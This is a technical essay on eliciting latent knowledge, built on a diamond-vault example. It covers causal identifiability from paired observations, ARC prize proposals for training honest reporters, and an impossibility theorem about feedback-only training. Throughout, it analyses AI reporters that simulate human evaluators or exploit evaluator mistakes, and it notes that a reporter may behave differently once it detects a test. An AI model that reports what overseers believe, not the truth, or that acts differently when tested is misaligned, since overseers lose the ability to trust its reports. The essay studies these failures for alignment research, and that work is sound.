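A quiet day and a hidden theft produce the same camera image. If the learner's data consist only of these images, the mixing function maps two different situations to one observation, so it has no inverse. Any encoder gives the same output for both, so no function of the image can equal $S$. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses the same two situations to tell the reporters apart. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, but a direct translator has to give different answers, so it must use information besides the image.

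Pairs of pictures don't help (inference). The hidden theft looks like a day on which nothing happened, and the film of the empty pedestal looks like an open theft. Suppose the diamond is safe in 970 of 1,000 frames, while 20 follow open thefts and 10 follow hidden thefts. A rival model without tampering, in which the diamond is safe in 980 frames, produces the same pictures. A learner therefore can't even tell from the data how often hidden thefts occur. The rival model needs only one latent variable, $E$, which a learner could recover perfectly. Anyone who checked that variable against the footage would conclude that it tracks the diamond.

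### What each kind of pair isolates

If the diamond sits on a pressure-sensitive shelf and the camera housing has a tamper sensor, an observation consists of the picture and both sensor readings, so all three variables leave a trace in it. Brehmer and colleagues require every causal variable, including $T$, to leave such a trace.

Their theorem also requires real-valued variables. So let $s$ be the diamond's position along the shelf in metres, $t$ the distance by which a device shifts the picture, and $e$ the position at which the picture shows the diamond:

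$$e=s+t+\varepsilon_e,$$

where $\varepsilon_e$ is the camera's own error. To keep the arithmetic simple, a theft here moves the diamond along the shelf.

| | $s$ | $t$ | $\varepsilon_e$ | $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Open theft | 7 | 0 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| Hidden theft | 7 | −5 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Tampering, diamond untouched | 2 | −5 | 0.3 | −2.7 |
| Picture replaced at random | 2 | 0 | – | 4.0 |

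**Tampering that leaves the diamond untouched** is the most useful kind for recovering the state. Only $s$ stays the same, so $s$ is the content in the sense of von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem, and a learner that searches for what the two observations share recovers it (inference). The tampering has to change the camera's error as well as the shift, because if the error stayed at 0.1, the learner could mix it with the position.

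The diamond can be moving. Yao and colleagues explain that in time series, variables that nobody intervenes on keep following their usual dynamics. This shared rule is also an invariance, and it identifies those variables as a block. A diamond on a turntable would qualify, provided the tampering doesn't affect the turntable (inference). The result extends to the variables that did change only if all the variables are independent of each other given the previous time step. A live picture depends on the diamond's current position, so this guarantee doesn't cover the evidence.

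**Hidden thefts** have the opposite effect. They change $s$ and $t$ but leave the picture the same, so the same learner would isolate the picture, possibly blended with the camera's error, and leave the state mixed with the tampering (inference). A careful thief also violates the assumption that an intervention sets values regardless of the old situation, since the shift of −5 hides the theft only because the diamond moved by 5.

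**Open thefts** change $s$ and $e$ in every pair and leave $t$ unchanged. By the criterion of Li and colleagues, state and evidence stay in one block, and the arrow between them cannot be recovered (inference). For example, a rival model can replace $e$ with $e+cs$ for any $c$. Another of their results, about single real-valued targets, still recovers $s$ from the block, because the camera's error makes position and picture differ slightly in every frame. The original vault has no such error, so if all the thefts are open and nobody tampers, $S$ and $E$ have the same value in every frame. No method can then separate them, because any function that equals one also equals the other throughout the data.

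With **separate perfect interventions** on all three variables, the theorem of Brehmer and colleagues identifies $s$, $t$ and $e$ up to order and rescaling, along with the arrows from $s$ and $t$ to $e$ (inference). The pairs must include some in which a person moves only the diamond, some in which only the shift changes, and some in which a random picture replaces the real one. Without the last kind, a rival model can replace the picture with the camera's error $e-s-t$ and drop both arrows. Brehmer and colleagues point out that safety can rule out some interventions, but here the owner could at least stage the thefts.

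### Yes-or-no variables and partial tampering

The theorem covers real-valued variables, so it doesn't apply to the diamond, which is either in the vault or not. Brehmer and colleagues' counterexample with angles suggests what can go wrong. It works because, if a dial's angle is uniformly distributed, turning the dial by any amount leaves that distribution unchanged.

Swapping heads and tails likewise preserves the distribution of a fair coin. Suppose the diamond is in the vault half of the time and the camera shows the wrong thing in 10 per cent of cases, so that

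$$E=S\oplus\varepsilon,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree. Tampering is now an intervention on $E$.

In the first case, open thefts, each intervention decides by a fair coin whether the diamond is in the vault afterwards, and the camera's error stays fixed. The pair $(S,E)$ then goes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ with probability $0.5\times0.1\times0.5=0.025$, and from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$ with the same probability. Every other transition is also as likely as the one with state and evidence swapped, so exchanging the two leaves the distribution of the data unchanged (inference). A model in which the picture controls the diamond therefore fits as well as the true one.

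Adding pairs in which a fair coin decides what the picture shows removes this symmetry but creates another problem. Let $D=S\oplus E$, which is 1 when the picture does not match the state of the vault.

| | $S$ | $E$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picture replaced by an empty pedestal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A rival model with the variables $S$ and $D$ and no arrow fits perfectly, because each intervention changes only one of them and makes it a fair coin flip (inference). The owner would still recover the state, but would not recover the arrow or get the picture as a separate variable. Faithfulness rules out the only other pairing, $E$ with $D$, because it would need an arrow between two statistically independent variables.

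Real thieves would break the symmetry, because they want the picture to show a diamond. If tampering produces a picture of a diamond 90 per cent of the time, then $D$ equals 1 after tampering with probability 0.1 when the diamond is there and 0.9 when it is gone. In the rival model, the new value of $D$ would depend on $S$, so the intervention would not be perfect. This asymmetry repairs only one step of the proof. Another step requires that a redrawn variable never take its old value again, but a redrawn binary variable often does.

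The theorem for discrete variables described earlier requires no interventions. To apply to $S$ and $E$, it would need at least five suitable measurements, as well as frames covering every combination of their values, including some in which the picture does not match the state of the vault (inference). It does not determine the direction of the arrow between $S$ and $E$.

Partial tampering interferes less with identifying the diamond's position than with identifying the picture variable. If a film covers half the lens, the picture still partly follows the diamond, so the intervention is imperfect. Brehmer and colleagues' counterexample then applies, so a rival model can add any multiple of $s$ to the picture variable. But the diamond's position stays the same within each pair, so the content theorem still isolates it (inference). The result changes if the device switches on only when somebody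 moves the diamond, because then no pair has tampering without the diamond moving, and the learner faces the same problem as with hidden thefts.

### Tampering that the data don't contain

A learner may have seen people steal the diamond and people tamper with the camera, but never both at once. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, study when data from some conditions determine what happens under others. They compare each condition $a$ with a reference condition $a_0$ by the log density ratio of the latent variables,

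$$\Delta_a(z)=\log p(z\mid a)-\log p(z\mid a_0).$$

If two models agree on the observed conditions, some map $\tau$ translates the second model's latent variables into the first's. The models agree on an unseen condition exactly when $\Delta'_a(z)=\Delta_a(\tau(z))$ holds there too, where $\Delta$ belongs to the first model and $\Delta'$ to the second.

Extrapolating to an unseen condition requires an assumption that links it to the observed ones. If conditions can affect the latent variables in any way, two models can behave identically in the observed conditions but differently in the unseen one.

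In a causal model, an intervention changes only its target's mechanism, so the probability ratios for two interventions with different targets multiply. Suppose the diamond is gone 1 per cent of the time on ordinary days and 50 per cent under the theft condition. Suppose also that the camera is shown a film of the diamond 1 per cent of the time on ordinary days and 50 per cent under the tampering condition. If the two events are independent, they occur together on ordinary days with probability 0.0001. Each condition multiplies this probability by 50, so under both conditions it becomes $0.0001\times2{,}500=0.25$. Data from open thefts and separate tampering can therefore determine what observations to expect from hidden thefts (inference).

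The result requires that the two acts not influence each other, which again excludes a thief who tailors the film to the theft. Every condition must also give positive density to the same combinations of latent values. A theft that always empties the vault violates this, and Yi and colleagues say their theory doesn't yet cover interventions that fix a variable at one value. Finally, the observations must carry enough information about the latent variables, so the result doesn't help a learner that has only the camera.

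Manipulations may interact, provided each interaction involves only a limited number of them. With ten manipulations that interact at most in pairs, the learner needs the ordinary condition, the ten single manipulations and the 45 pairs. Those 56 conditions determine all 1,024 combinations.

Predicting what will happen is a different task from recovering the state from an observation. An encoder that recovers $S$ for every combination of latent values still does so when their proportions change, as long as the mixing function stays the same (inference). In practice, rare combinations are hard to learn. If a hidden theft has a probability of 0.0001 per frame, a data set of 10,000 frames contains one on average, and a single frame hardly constrains what a network does with similar frames.

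A new trick can also change the mixing function. Christiano and colleagues consider an outcome in which the AI system's actions replace the diamond with a fake. If the fake weighs as much as the diamond, the shelf doesn't register the swap, and $S$ disappears from the observations as it did with the camera alone.

### A state that shows only over time

In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The first attempt takes a second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth, which takes about 2 milliseconds, the screen goes up between two frames. In the earlier attempts, a single frame taken after the screen is up looks the same as one from a day without a robbery, but longer footage shows the screen going up.

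This suggests treating a stretch of footage as one observation. If some function $m$ satisfies

$$S_\tau=m(x_{\tau-k},\dots,x_\tau)$$

at each time $\tau$, the footage determines the state even though the latest frame doesn't, and a theorem that needs the state to be recoverable from the observation may apply to the footage as a whole (inference). For the tenth attempt there is no such function, whatever the length $k$. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* cites a paper on this kind of problem, *CaRiNG* (2024), about learning temporal causal representations when the generation process is not invertible.

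Later observations can also help. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, 2019) trains recurrent networks to predict the next observations from past actions and observations, then groups histories into the coarsest set of states that still allows this prediction. The resulting states proved useful for choosing actions in several partly observable tasks. If a guard opens the vault in front of the camera every Friday, then on Tuesday a history that includes a theft predicts a different Friday from one without, so the two histories belong to different states even if the film is still running (inference). They would belong to the same state if nobody ever opened the vault and nothing else depended on the diamond. The history must also contain some sign of the theft, such as the actions that led to it.

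A variable may also be missing from some observations but visible in others. Yi and colleagues list *A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) among the results that give guarantees in partly observable settings without intervention labels. Such a guarantee would be of limited use for the vault. Frames from days when the shelf sensor works can establish that a variable for the diamond exists, but they can't supply its value on a day when neither the sensor nor the context reveals it (inference).

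### Which coordinate is the state?

Suppose a learner has successfully recovered three coordinates, with arrows A → B and C → B. The theorem leaves their order open, so the learner can't tell from the order which one is the state. B must be the picture, since it's the only one with causes. A and C are the diamond and the tampering, but the graph doesn't show which is which, because swapping their names preserves both arrows.

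More generally, an analyst who knows the true graph can identify the state from the arrows if no rearrangement of the variables that preserves the arrows puts another variable in the state's place (inference). In a model with only the diamond and the picture, the state is the cause. With three variables, the analyst needs more than the arrows. The equivalence that Brehmer and colleagues define also preserves how often each intervention occurs, so an owner who knows that the diamond moved in 80 of 1,000 pairs and that somebody tampered in 20 could tell A from C.

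Knowing the true graph may be harder than it sounds. If a guard watches the picture and locks the diamond away whenever something looks wrong, the picture affects the vault's later state. If the lamp above the pedestal is a latent variable, it is another cause of the picture.

Labels are a more direct way to separate the vault's state from what its camera shows. Suppose the owner opens the vault after one theft that the camera shows and one that it doesn't, finds the diamond gone both times, and checks which coordinates have changed since the diamond was last there.

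| Coordinate | Open theft | Hidden theft | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | changed | changed | the diamond |
| B | changed | stayed | the picture |
| C | stayed | changed | the tampering |

Only the state of the vault changes in both open and hidden thefts. If the only candidates are the diamond and the picture, one labelled hidden theft is enough to tell them apart, given an earlier frame in which the diamond was known to be safe. That frame is needed because recovery also doesn't determine which value of a coordinate means "present". The owner can't distinguish these two candidates by labelling open thefts, however many there are, because both change in each one. With 1,000 candidates, ten labelled events would be enough if each eliminated half of those remaining.

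The label has to come from somebody who looked in the vault. A person who labels the hidden theft from the footage will say that the diamond is there, and that label favors B. Answers that people give only when they are confident don't distinguish between the two reporters, because in those cases the footage and the vault agree.

All this assumes that the state is a single coordinate. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that stores what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. A translator would have to search the stored points for the diamond and report which of these regions it is in. If the learner recovers the points only as a block, the owner has to find a function of the whole block, and many functions fit a single labelled theft.

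### Activations in place of the picture

A predictor's activations, the numbers its units compute for a given input, can also serve as the observation $x$. They may contain more information than the picture. A quiet day and a hidden theft lead to the same predicted footage, but the predictor also receives the planned actions, which differ. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that is a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities attached. It fixes the variables for the earlier footage and the actions, then computes the probabilities of the others. If it predicts a picture of the diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering has to appear somewhere in those probabilities. The mixing function from state to activations may therefore be invertible even when the one from state to picture is not.

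The learner can recover from activations the probability that the predictor assigns to $S$, but not $S$ itself (inference). This probability is a continuous quantity between 0 and 1, which helps because Brehmer and colleagues note that their theorem extends to variables confined to an interval. But if most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, learning may be as difficult as with a yes-or-no variable.

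The less convenient consequence concerns pairs in which somebody tampers and leaves the diamond alone. Suppose the predictor assigns a theft a prior probability of 1 per cent. Its input then shows an empty pedestal, which happens in 90 per cent of thefts and on 1 per cent of days without one. The probability of a theft rises to

$$\frac{0.01\times0.9}{0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.01}\approx0.48 .$$

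If the camera was showing a film of an empty pedestal, the vault's state is the same in both halves of the pair, but the predictor's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.48. A method that keeps what stays the same would discard the coordinate the owner wants (inference). To avoid this, the predictor's input has to reveal the tampering, for example by listing it among the actions.

The causal arrows also need care, because in the world the diamond affects the picture, while in the predictor the earlier footage affects the estimated probability that the diamond is there, which then affects the predicted footage. An analyst who assumes that the predictor's most upstream variable represents the state of the vault would wrongly pick the earlier footage (inference).

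Activations make it easier to obtain true counterfactual pairs, because one can run the same predictor twice, changing one action and keeping every other input and random number fixed. But changing an input may affect many internal variables at once, so it isn't equivalent to setting the variable for the diamond. Editing the activations directly avoids going through the input, but requires knowing where the variable is.

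A predictor may have no fixed place in its activations for whether the diamond is in the vault. The Alignment Research Center considers a predictor that describes the world as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes the situation described. A fact's position in the list may depend on the order in which the predictor arrived at the other facts. The map from states to activations would then be neither smooth nor one-to-one, unless the latent variables also included the order and the wording. Theorems that assume a smooth, invertible mixing function would not cover such a predictor, even if its activations contained everything needed to tell whether the diamond was there (inference).

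## Using pairs to train a model to report the state, and what feedback alone cannot do

Even if a predictor's activations determine whether the diamond is in the vault, researchers still have to train a reporter to read this from the activations rather than infer what a person watching the camera would believe. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to do this. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Three of the strategies compare pairs: two situations with the same picture, two nearly identical situations, or the predictor's internal states before and after an edit.

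For each strategy, the Alignment Research Center looked for a counterexample, a conceivable predictor for which training would favour a dishonest reporter. A proposal won a prize if it survived all the counterexamples listed so far. Most of these counterexamples depend on the assumption that simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state. A counterexample therefore shows that a strategy is not guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail on an actual network.

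### Rewarding answers that differ when the picture doesn't

Of the two reporters, only the direct translator gives different answers for a quiet day and a hidden theft. This suggests rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, either because they are harder to predict or because they respond more to changes in the predictor's state.

A reporter's answers can vary for the wrong reason. The reporter can use the predictor's activations as a random seed, meaning arbitrary numbers that determine a random draw, to pick one of the situations that a person would consider compatible with the picture. Suppose 1,000 frames all show the diamond, but 50 of them follow hidden thefts, and a person would put the chance of a hidden theft at 5 per cent.

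| Reporter | Frames in which it reports a theft | Correct reports of theft | Entropy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Direct translator | 50 | 50 | 0.29 bits |
| Random draw with the person's odds | about 50 | 2.5 on average | 0.29 bits |
| Coin toss | about 500 | 25 on average | 1 bit |

A reward for entropy favours the coin toss over both the direct translator and the random draw, and it can't distinguish between those two. The training answers don't help distinguish them either, because in the situations they cover, the person's probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that the random draw almost always gives the expected answer.

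Von Kügelgen and colleagues' method for separating content from style also rewards varied outputs, but it requires the outputs to match within pairs that share content. Pairs in which somebody tampered with the camera but left the diamond alone would add that requirement here. A reporter that made a new random draw for every frame would then fail. It would still pass if it seeded the draw with something else both frames share, such as the date (inference).

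The largest group of prize-winning proposals rewarded useful answers instead of varied ones. A second model uses the reporter's answers to perform a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers would be of little use to this model if its computing power is limited. The Alignment Research Center objects that answers can convey useful information through choices unrelated to whether they are true.

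### Requiring similar answers in similar situations

Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal that requires the reporter to be continuous. In the earlier example of the robber's screen, the ninth attempt takes about 4 milliseconds. The tenth takes about 2 and is the first to fit between two frames. The two attempts are almost the same, and a direct translator reports the diamond gone after both, but a human simulator reports it gone after the ninth and safe after the tenth.

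Training could penalise such jumps. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the predictor's activations in two similar situations, and let $r(h)$ be the probability the reporter gives that the diamond is there. One possible penalty is

$$\frac{|r(h)-r(h')|}{\lVert h-h'\rVert}.$$

If the activations differ only in a number that records how many seconds the screen takes, the distance between them is $1/256-1/512=1/512$. The human simulator's answer changes from 0 to 1, so its penalty is 512. The direct translator's penalty is 0.

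The jump occurs because a human simulator in effect inverts the map from the world to what a person sees, and the inverse of a continuous map can be discontinuous. Many of the identifiability theorems assume a smooth inverse, which rules out such jumps, but the vault's camera has no smooth inverse.

The strategy also needs the predictor's activations to change little when the world changes little, and the world to change little when the activations do. The predictor that describes the world in sentences doesn't meet this requirement. One could train the predictor to use a more continuous representation, but the Alignment Research Center doubts that one always exists. The world can also change abruptly. For example, a slight difference in momentum can determine whether a ball rolled up a hill comes back or ends up on the other side.

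In the vault, this can penalize the direct translator instead of the human simulator. Suppose a film of the diamond is already playing when a thief forces the lock, and the lock breaks only above a certain force. Two attempts just below and just above that force start from nearly identical states, but the diamond is safe after the first and gone after the second. If the activations record the force and not the outcome, the direct translator's answer must change sharply between the two attempts, so it is penalized. The human simulator reports the diamond safe both times and is not penalized (inference).

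### Editing the predictor through the reporter

Abram Demski's proposal, which also won a prize, uses the reporter to define causal interventions on the predictor. It is easiest to follow if the predictor is a Bayes net:

1. A person questions the reporter about some situation.
2. The person, or a random draw, chooses a question and a different answer to it, such as "no" to "Is the diamond in the vault?"
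3. The training procedure searches for the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
4. The predictor recomputes everything downstream of the change.
5. The reporter answers other questions from the new state, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible. Implausible answers count against the reporter.

Take a predictor with four variables: the diamond $S$, the tampering $T$, the picture $E$ and the reading $W$ of a pressure-sensitive shelf, where $W = 1$ when something lies on the shelf. Suppose a person judges the diamond by the picture and the shelf by its reading.

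| | $S$ | $T$ | $E$ | $W$ | The reporter's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1 | none | 1 | 1 | Diamond there, shelf loaded |
| Direct translator: change $S$ | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | Diamond gone, shelf empty |
| Human simulator: change $E$ | 1 | none | 0 | 1 | Diamond gone, shelf loaded |

The direct translator's answer depends on $S$, so the smallest edit that changes the answer removes the diamond, which also changes the picture and the shelf reading. The human simulator's answer depends on $E$, so the smallest edit changes the picture instead. This has no effect on the shelf, which depends only on the diamond, so the answers now describe a stolen diamond that still weighs down its shelf. A faulty shelf could explain one such inconsistency, so the person would need to ask about many other effects of a theft.

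The person can also ask for a harder edit, in which the diamond is gone but everything a person can see stays the same. For the direct translator, this edit removes the diamond, starts the film and puts a weight on the shelf. No such edit exists for a pure human simulator, because its answer depends only on what the person sees and can't change while that stays fixed.

Unlike real footage, this would give the person a hidden theft that she knows about, because she asked for it. She can ask for one however complicated the situation is. The reporter must answer the follow-up questions without being told about the edit, since it could otherwise simulate a person who knows about the theft.

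The edit also produces a counterfactual pair inside the predictor. But Brehmer and colleagues' theorem assumes that each intervention sets one variable of the true model, whereas here the reporter being tested determines what the edit changes.

#### Which edit is the right one

A small edit is meant to act like an ideal intervention, which changes its target directly and other variables only through their dependence on that target. But the search may find a larger edit. For the human simulator in the table, changing both the picture and the shelf reading would make them consistent with an empty vault. A penalty on the size of the edit helps only if it outweighs the reporter's gain from passing the plausibility check.

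Recomputing downstream variables is also ambiguous if the predictor doesn't calculate in causal order. Suppose nobody has tampered with the camera and the picture shows the diamond. Setting $S$ to 0 as an intervention leaves $T$ at "none", so the picture changes to an empty pedestal and the theft is visible. But the predictor might instead treat $S=0$ as new information and keep the original picture. It then has to infer that a film is hiding the theft, because a missing diamond can't appear in the picture any other way.

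The person judges plausibility by her own beliefs about causes, and the predictor may have better ones. If she thinks that the shelf reacts to a theft immediately, but the predictor has learned that it takes an hour, an honest reporter's answers will look wrong to her. One remedy is to average the penalty over several causal models, weighted by how probable people consider them. This reduces the effect of a single mistaken belief, but it still penalises an honest reporter whose answers fit only a model that people think unlikely.

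The Alignment Research Center's main objection concerns reporters that depend on many scattered parts of the predictor. The proposal works best if each answer depends on a small, fixed set of variables, as it does in the Bayes net above. The predictor that keeps a list of sentences has no fixed place for the fact about the diamond. Removing the diamond properly might require changing dozens of claims. Changing only the sentence about the diamond would be a much smaller edit, but the other claims would still describe a vault with the diamond in it.

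Problems can arise even with two numbers. Suppose the predictor stores whether the vault's lamp is on as $a$, and stores the diamond's state $S$ only in combination with the lamp's, as $b=a\oplus S$, with $\oplus$ defined as before. Then $S=a\oplus b$. Initially, the lamp is on and the diamond is there.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Lamp | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1 | 0 | on | there |
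| Change $b$ | 1 | 1 | on | gone |
| Change $a$ | 0 | 0 | off | gone |

Both edits change a single number and remove the diamond, but one also turns off the lamp. Selecting the smallest change therefore doesn't rule out either edit (inference). To follow Zaghw and colleagues' advice and set whole blocks, someone would first have to find the block that holds the lamp and the diamond.

An edit can also reveal that a test is under way, so a reporter that passes the test may still behave differently in ordinary use.

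### True answers and honest answers

An impossibility theorem from June 2026 concerns what developers can achieve with feedback on answers alone. It represents the problem as a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with three kinds of variables. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables are what the AI system chooses, and utility variables are what training rewards. The arrows into a decision show what the system observes before choosing. For the vault, one chance variable $Y$ could be whether the diamond is there, the decision $D$ is the system's answer, and the utility $U$ is 1 if the feedback marks the answer as correct and 0 otherwise.

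There are two diagrams, one for the true structure of the environment and one for the system's own model of it. An answer is truthful if it matches the true value, $D=Y$. It is honest if it is the most probable value of $Y$ in the system's own model, given what the system observes:

$$D\in\arg\max_y\,\Pr\nolimits_{\text{system}}(Y=y\mid\text{observations}).$$

A football referee can be honest but wrong if he repeats a mistaken call from linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. Another referee, who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, may be honest but wrong even when they are always right.

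This definition depends only on the system's best guess, not on how sure it is. The predictor in the earlier example saw an empty pedestal and put the probability of a theft at 0.48, so its honest answer is that the diamond is still there. This is also the best answer to give if correct answers are rewarded, since it is right with probability 0.52.

Truthful and honest answers coincide when the system's observations determine $Y$ and the system is capable enough. The proof uses an earlier theorem about environments in which the best answers depend on the state of the world and the system's answers affect only its reward. In almost all such environments, a system that performs nearly optimally under a wide enough range of changes must have a nearly accurate causal model. If the system forgoes at most $\delta$ of the achievable reward, the probabilities in its model are off by at most a constant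 times $\delta$. When this error is below one half, the true value has a higher probability than all others combined, so the system's best guess is correct.

The requirement that the observations determine $Y$ corresponds to the invertibility assumption in the identifiability theorems. A system whose only input is the camera picture doesn't meet this requirement. In the rest of this argument, the system has more information than the people who grade its answers.

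### When the evaluator makes mistakes

In practice, the reward comes from an evaluator, a person or some other mechanism, that marks an answer correct if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An evaluation simulator is a system that always gives the answer the evaluator believes. It generalises the human simulator of Christiano and colleagues to any evaluator.

Suppose the system is certain that the diamond is gone. If the evaluator errs at random in 10 per cent of cases, reporting the theft earns an expected reward of 0.9 and denying it earns 0.1, so honesty still earns more. If the film of the diamond always fools the evaluator, reporting the theft earns 0 and denying it earns 1. The system can then learn to predict the evaluator's mistake, because the best guess about the evaluator's verdict, given what the system observes, differs from the best guess about the truth.

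A system is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every training environment. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such system is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. The proof follows from the arithmetic above. When the two guesses differ, only the evaluator's answer is optimal, and a sufficiently capable system with enough information knows that this answer is false.

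Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. In its motivating example, developers use an engineer's labels to train a system to judge whether code is correct. All the labels are right, but the system later has to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

| Code | Correct? | Engineer's verdict | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
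| In training, no fault | yes | correct | correct | correct |
| In training, obvious fault | no | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| After training, subtle fault | no | correct | faulty | correct |

The two systems give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward. According to the theorem, a training strategy that doesn't distinguish between robustly capable systems may therefore produce the evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes mistakes in some environment outside training.

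The proof compares two reward functions, one for matching the best guess about the truth and one for matching the evaluator. When the evaluator is always right, both functions have the same optimal answers. One can construct a system that optimises the second function both during and outside training. During training, this system is also optimal under the first function, so the feedback cannot rule it out. In a new environment where the evaluator errs, the system remains competent but pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

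This is the same kind of failure as with the rotated model of the loose gauge, and a million more correct labels from the same training environments wouldn't help.

Labels from another source help with the cases they cover. For example, a developer could plant faults in working code that an engineer who saw only the code would miss, and label the results correctly. Each original and its altered version would form a pair. A system that simulates the engineer would then lose reward. But the evaluator is now someone who knows about the planted faults, and the theorem applies again if that person would miss faults nobody planted (inference).

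The Alignment Research Center raised much the same problem for contest entries that proposed training the reporter on a sequence of increasingly careful overseers, $H(1),\dots,H(N)$, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate $H(M)$, an overseer who is more careful than any in training but can still be fooled.

### What the theorem covers

The result shows that training on feedback alone cannot rule out an evaluation simulator. It doesn't show that such training usually produces one, or how likely that is. In the code example, the honest and dishonest systems are equally compatible with the training.

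The theorem assumes that the training method is indifferent. Actual methods favour some of the systems that earn full reward over others, because of the architecture, the starting point and the order of the data. But the formal definition counts a method as indifferent if, for all the developers know, it may produce either system, so only a method known to favour honest systems would fall outside the theorem. An unknown bias toward honesty might lead to honest systems, but it wouldn't give anyone grounds for certainty. If simulating the evaluator is simpler than reporting the truth, as the contest's counterexamples assume, a preference for simple solutions would make training more likely to produce a system that simulates the evaluator.

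The theorem also assumes that the true diagram and the system's own diagram contain the same variables, and that a question refers clearly to one of them. This excludes the predictor that stores what is at each point in space and has no variable for "in the vault". The theorem therefore shows that feedback can fail even when no translation is needed. Without this assumption, the definition of honesty would need revision, because a system can't report its best guess about a variable that its model lacks. The results cover only questions about the values of variables, not questions about what causes what.

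### Evidence from inside the model

The theorem covers training strategies that depend only on how the system behaves. Two systems may give identical answers but compute them differently, so a training objective that also uses their activations could in principle score the honest system higher. The theorem doesn't rule out such objectives, but that doesn't show that any of them works.

The proof of Theorem 5.2 shows one obstacle. It constructs an evaluation simulator with an accurate model of the world, so the simulator's activations may contain a good variable for whether the code is faulty. A method that recovered this variable would find it in both systems, even though they differ in whether the answer depends on it.

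To test that dependence, a developer could produce a pair of internal states in which the variable for the fault changes and everything the engineer would notice stays the same. The honest system's answer would change, but the evaluation simulator's wouldn't (inference). This resembles the harder edit in Demski's proposal, but the developer would have to locate the variable without relying on the reporter under test. The developer could use an identifiability theorem for pairs to do this if the theorem's assumptions held for the activations, including the assumption that the pairs contain the right interventions.

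Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a search for a different kind of internal evidence, an explanation of why a network behaves as it does. For example, a predictor may predict that a diamond present at one moment will be present at the next. The Center doesn't expect anyone to prove from a complex predictor's weights that this pattern holds on average, but it thinks people should be able to explain the pattern in some weaker sense. It had not yet found an adequate definition of such an explanation.

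## Pairs of texts and the internal states of language models

To test whether a language model's answers depend on the state or on the evidence, a developer has to find both variables in its activations. For each token, a word or part of a word, the model keeps a vector of thousands of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Pairs are easy to make, since anyone can write two texts with a known difference and run the same network on both. But a language model may represent many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, and then no invertible map can recover them all. The theorems for language models are therefore about recovering only some of the concepts.

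### Concepts as directions

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that language models often encode a concept, such as the sentiment of a sentence, along a direction. It defines a simple concept as a vector $a$ in a latent space. An observation $x=f(z)$ has value $b$ of the concept if $\langle a,z\rangle=b$. The points with a given value form a flat slice of the space (an affine subspace), and different values give parallel slices. The mixing function $f$ can be any differentiable function that maps different points to different observations.

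The data consist of one ordinary dataset and several others in which somebody has selected observations with roughly a given value of a concept. If $p$ is the ordinary density, the selected density is

$$p_b(z)\;\propto\;p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(b-\langle a,z\rangle)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose one dataset selects texts where the concept's value $\langle a,z\rangle$ is around 1 and another selects texts where it is around $-1$, both with $\sigma=1$. The log ratio of their densities is then $2\langle a,z\rangle$ plus a constant, because everything else cancels, as it does with two interventions on the same gauge. A perfect classifier between the datasets therefore computes the concept, however strongly it correlates with other concepts in ordinary text. This involves neither interventions nor matched pairs.

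A dataset may also select on several concepts at once, and the learner does not need to know which ones. For $n$ linearly independent concepts, $n+2$ datasets are typically enough to recover each concept's value up to order, scale and shift. The selected values must vary enough, and for any two concepts some dataset must select on the first but not the second. In a latent space with 1,000 dimensions, five concepts would need about seven datasets, while methods that recover every latent variable would need about 1,000 datasets.

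By the theorem, the learner recovers whatever concept was used to select the texts. If people choose texts they believe to be true, that concept is apparent truth, and the learner gets a direction for the evidence that a text is true (inference).

Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with two to four concepts and three to eight latent dimensions. They used a contrastive method similar to that of Buchholz and colleagues. The mean correlations between learned and true concepts ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

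In their experiment with a language model, they instead assume that LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, already represents truth along a direction, and they look for that direction using labelled pairs of true and false answers to the same questions. An existing technique averages the differences between the two answers' activations and adds the result to the model's activations while it runs. Differences unrelated to truth should cancel in the average. For example, if two pairs differ by $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, the average is $(2,0)$. But if the true answers are also more cautious in tone, the differences might be $(2,1)$ and $(2,0.8)$, and the average $(2,0.9)$ would include the difference in tone.

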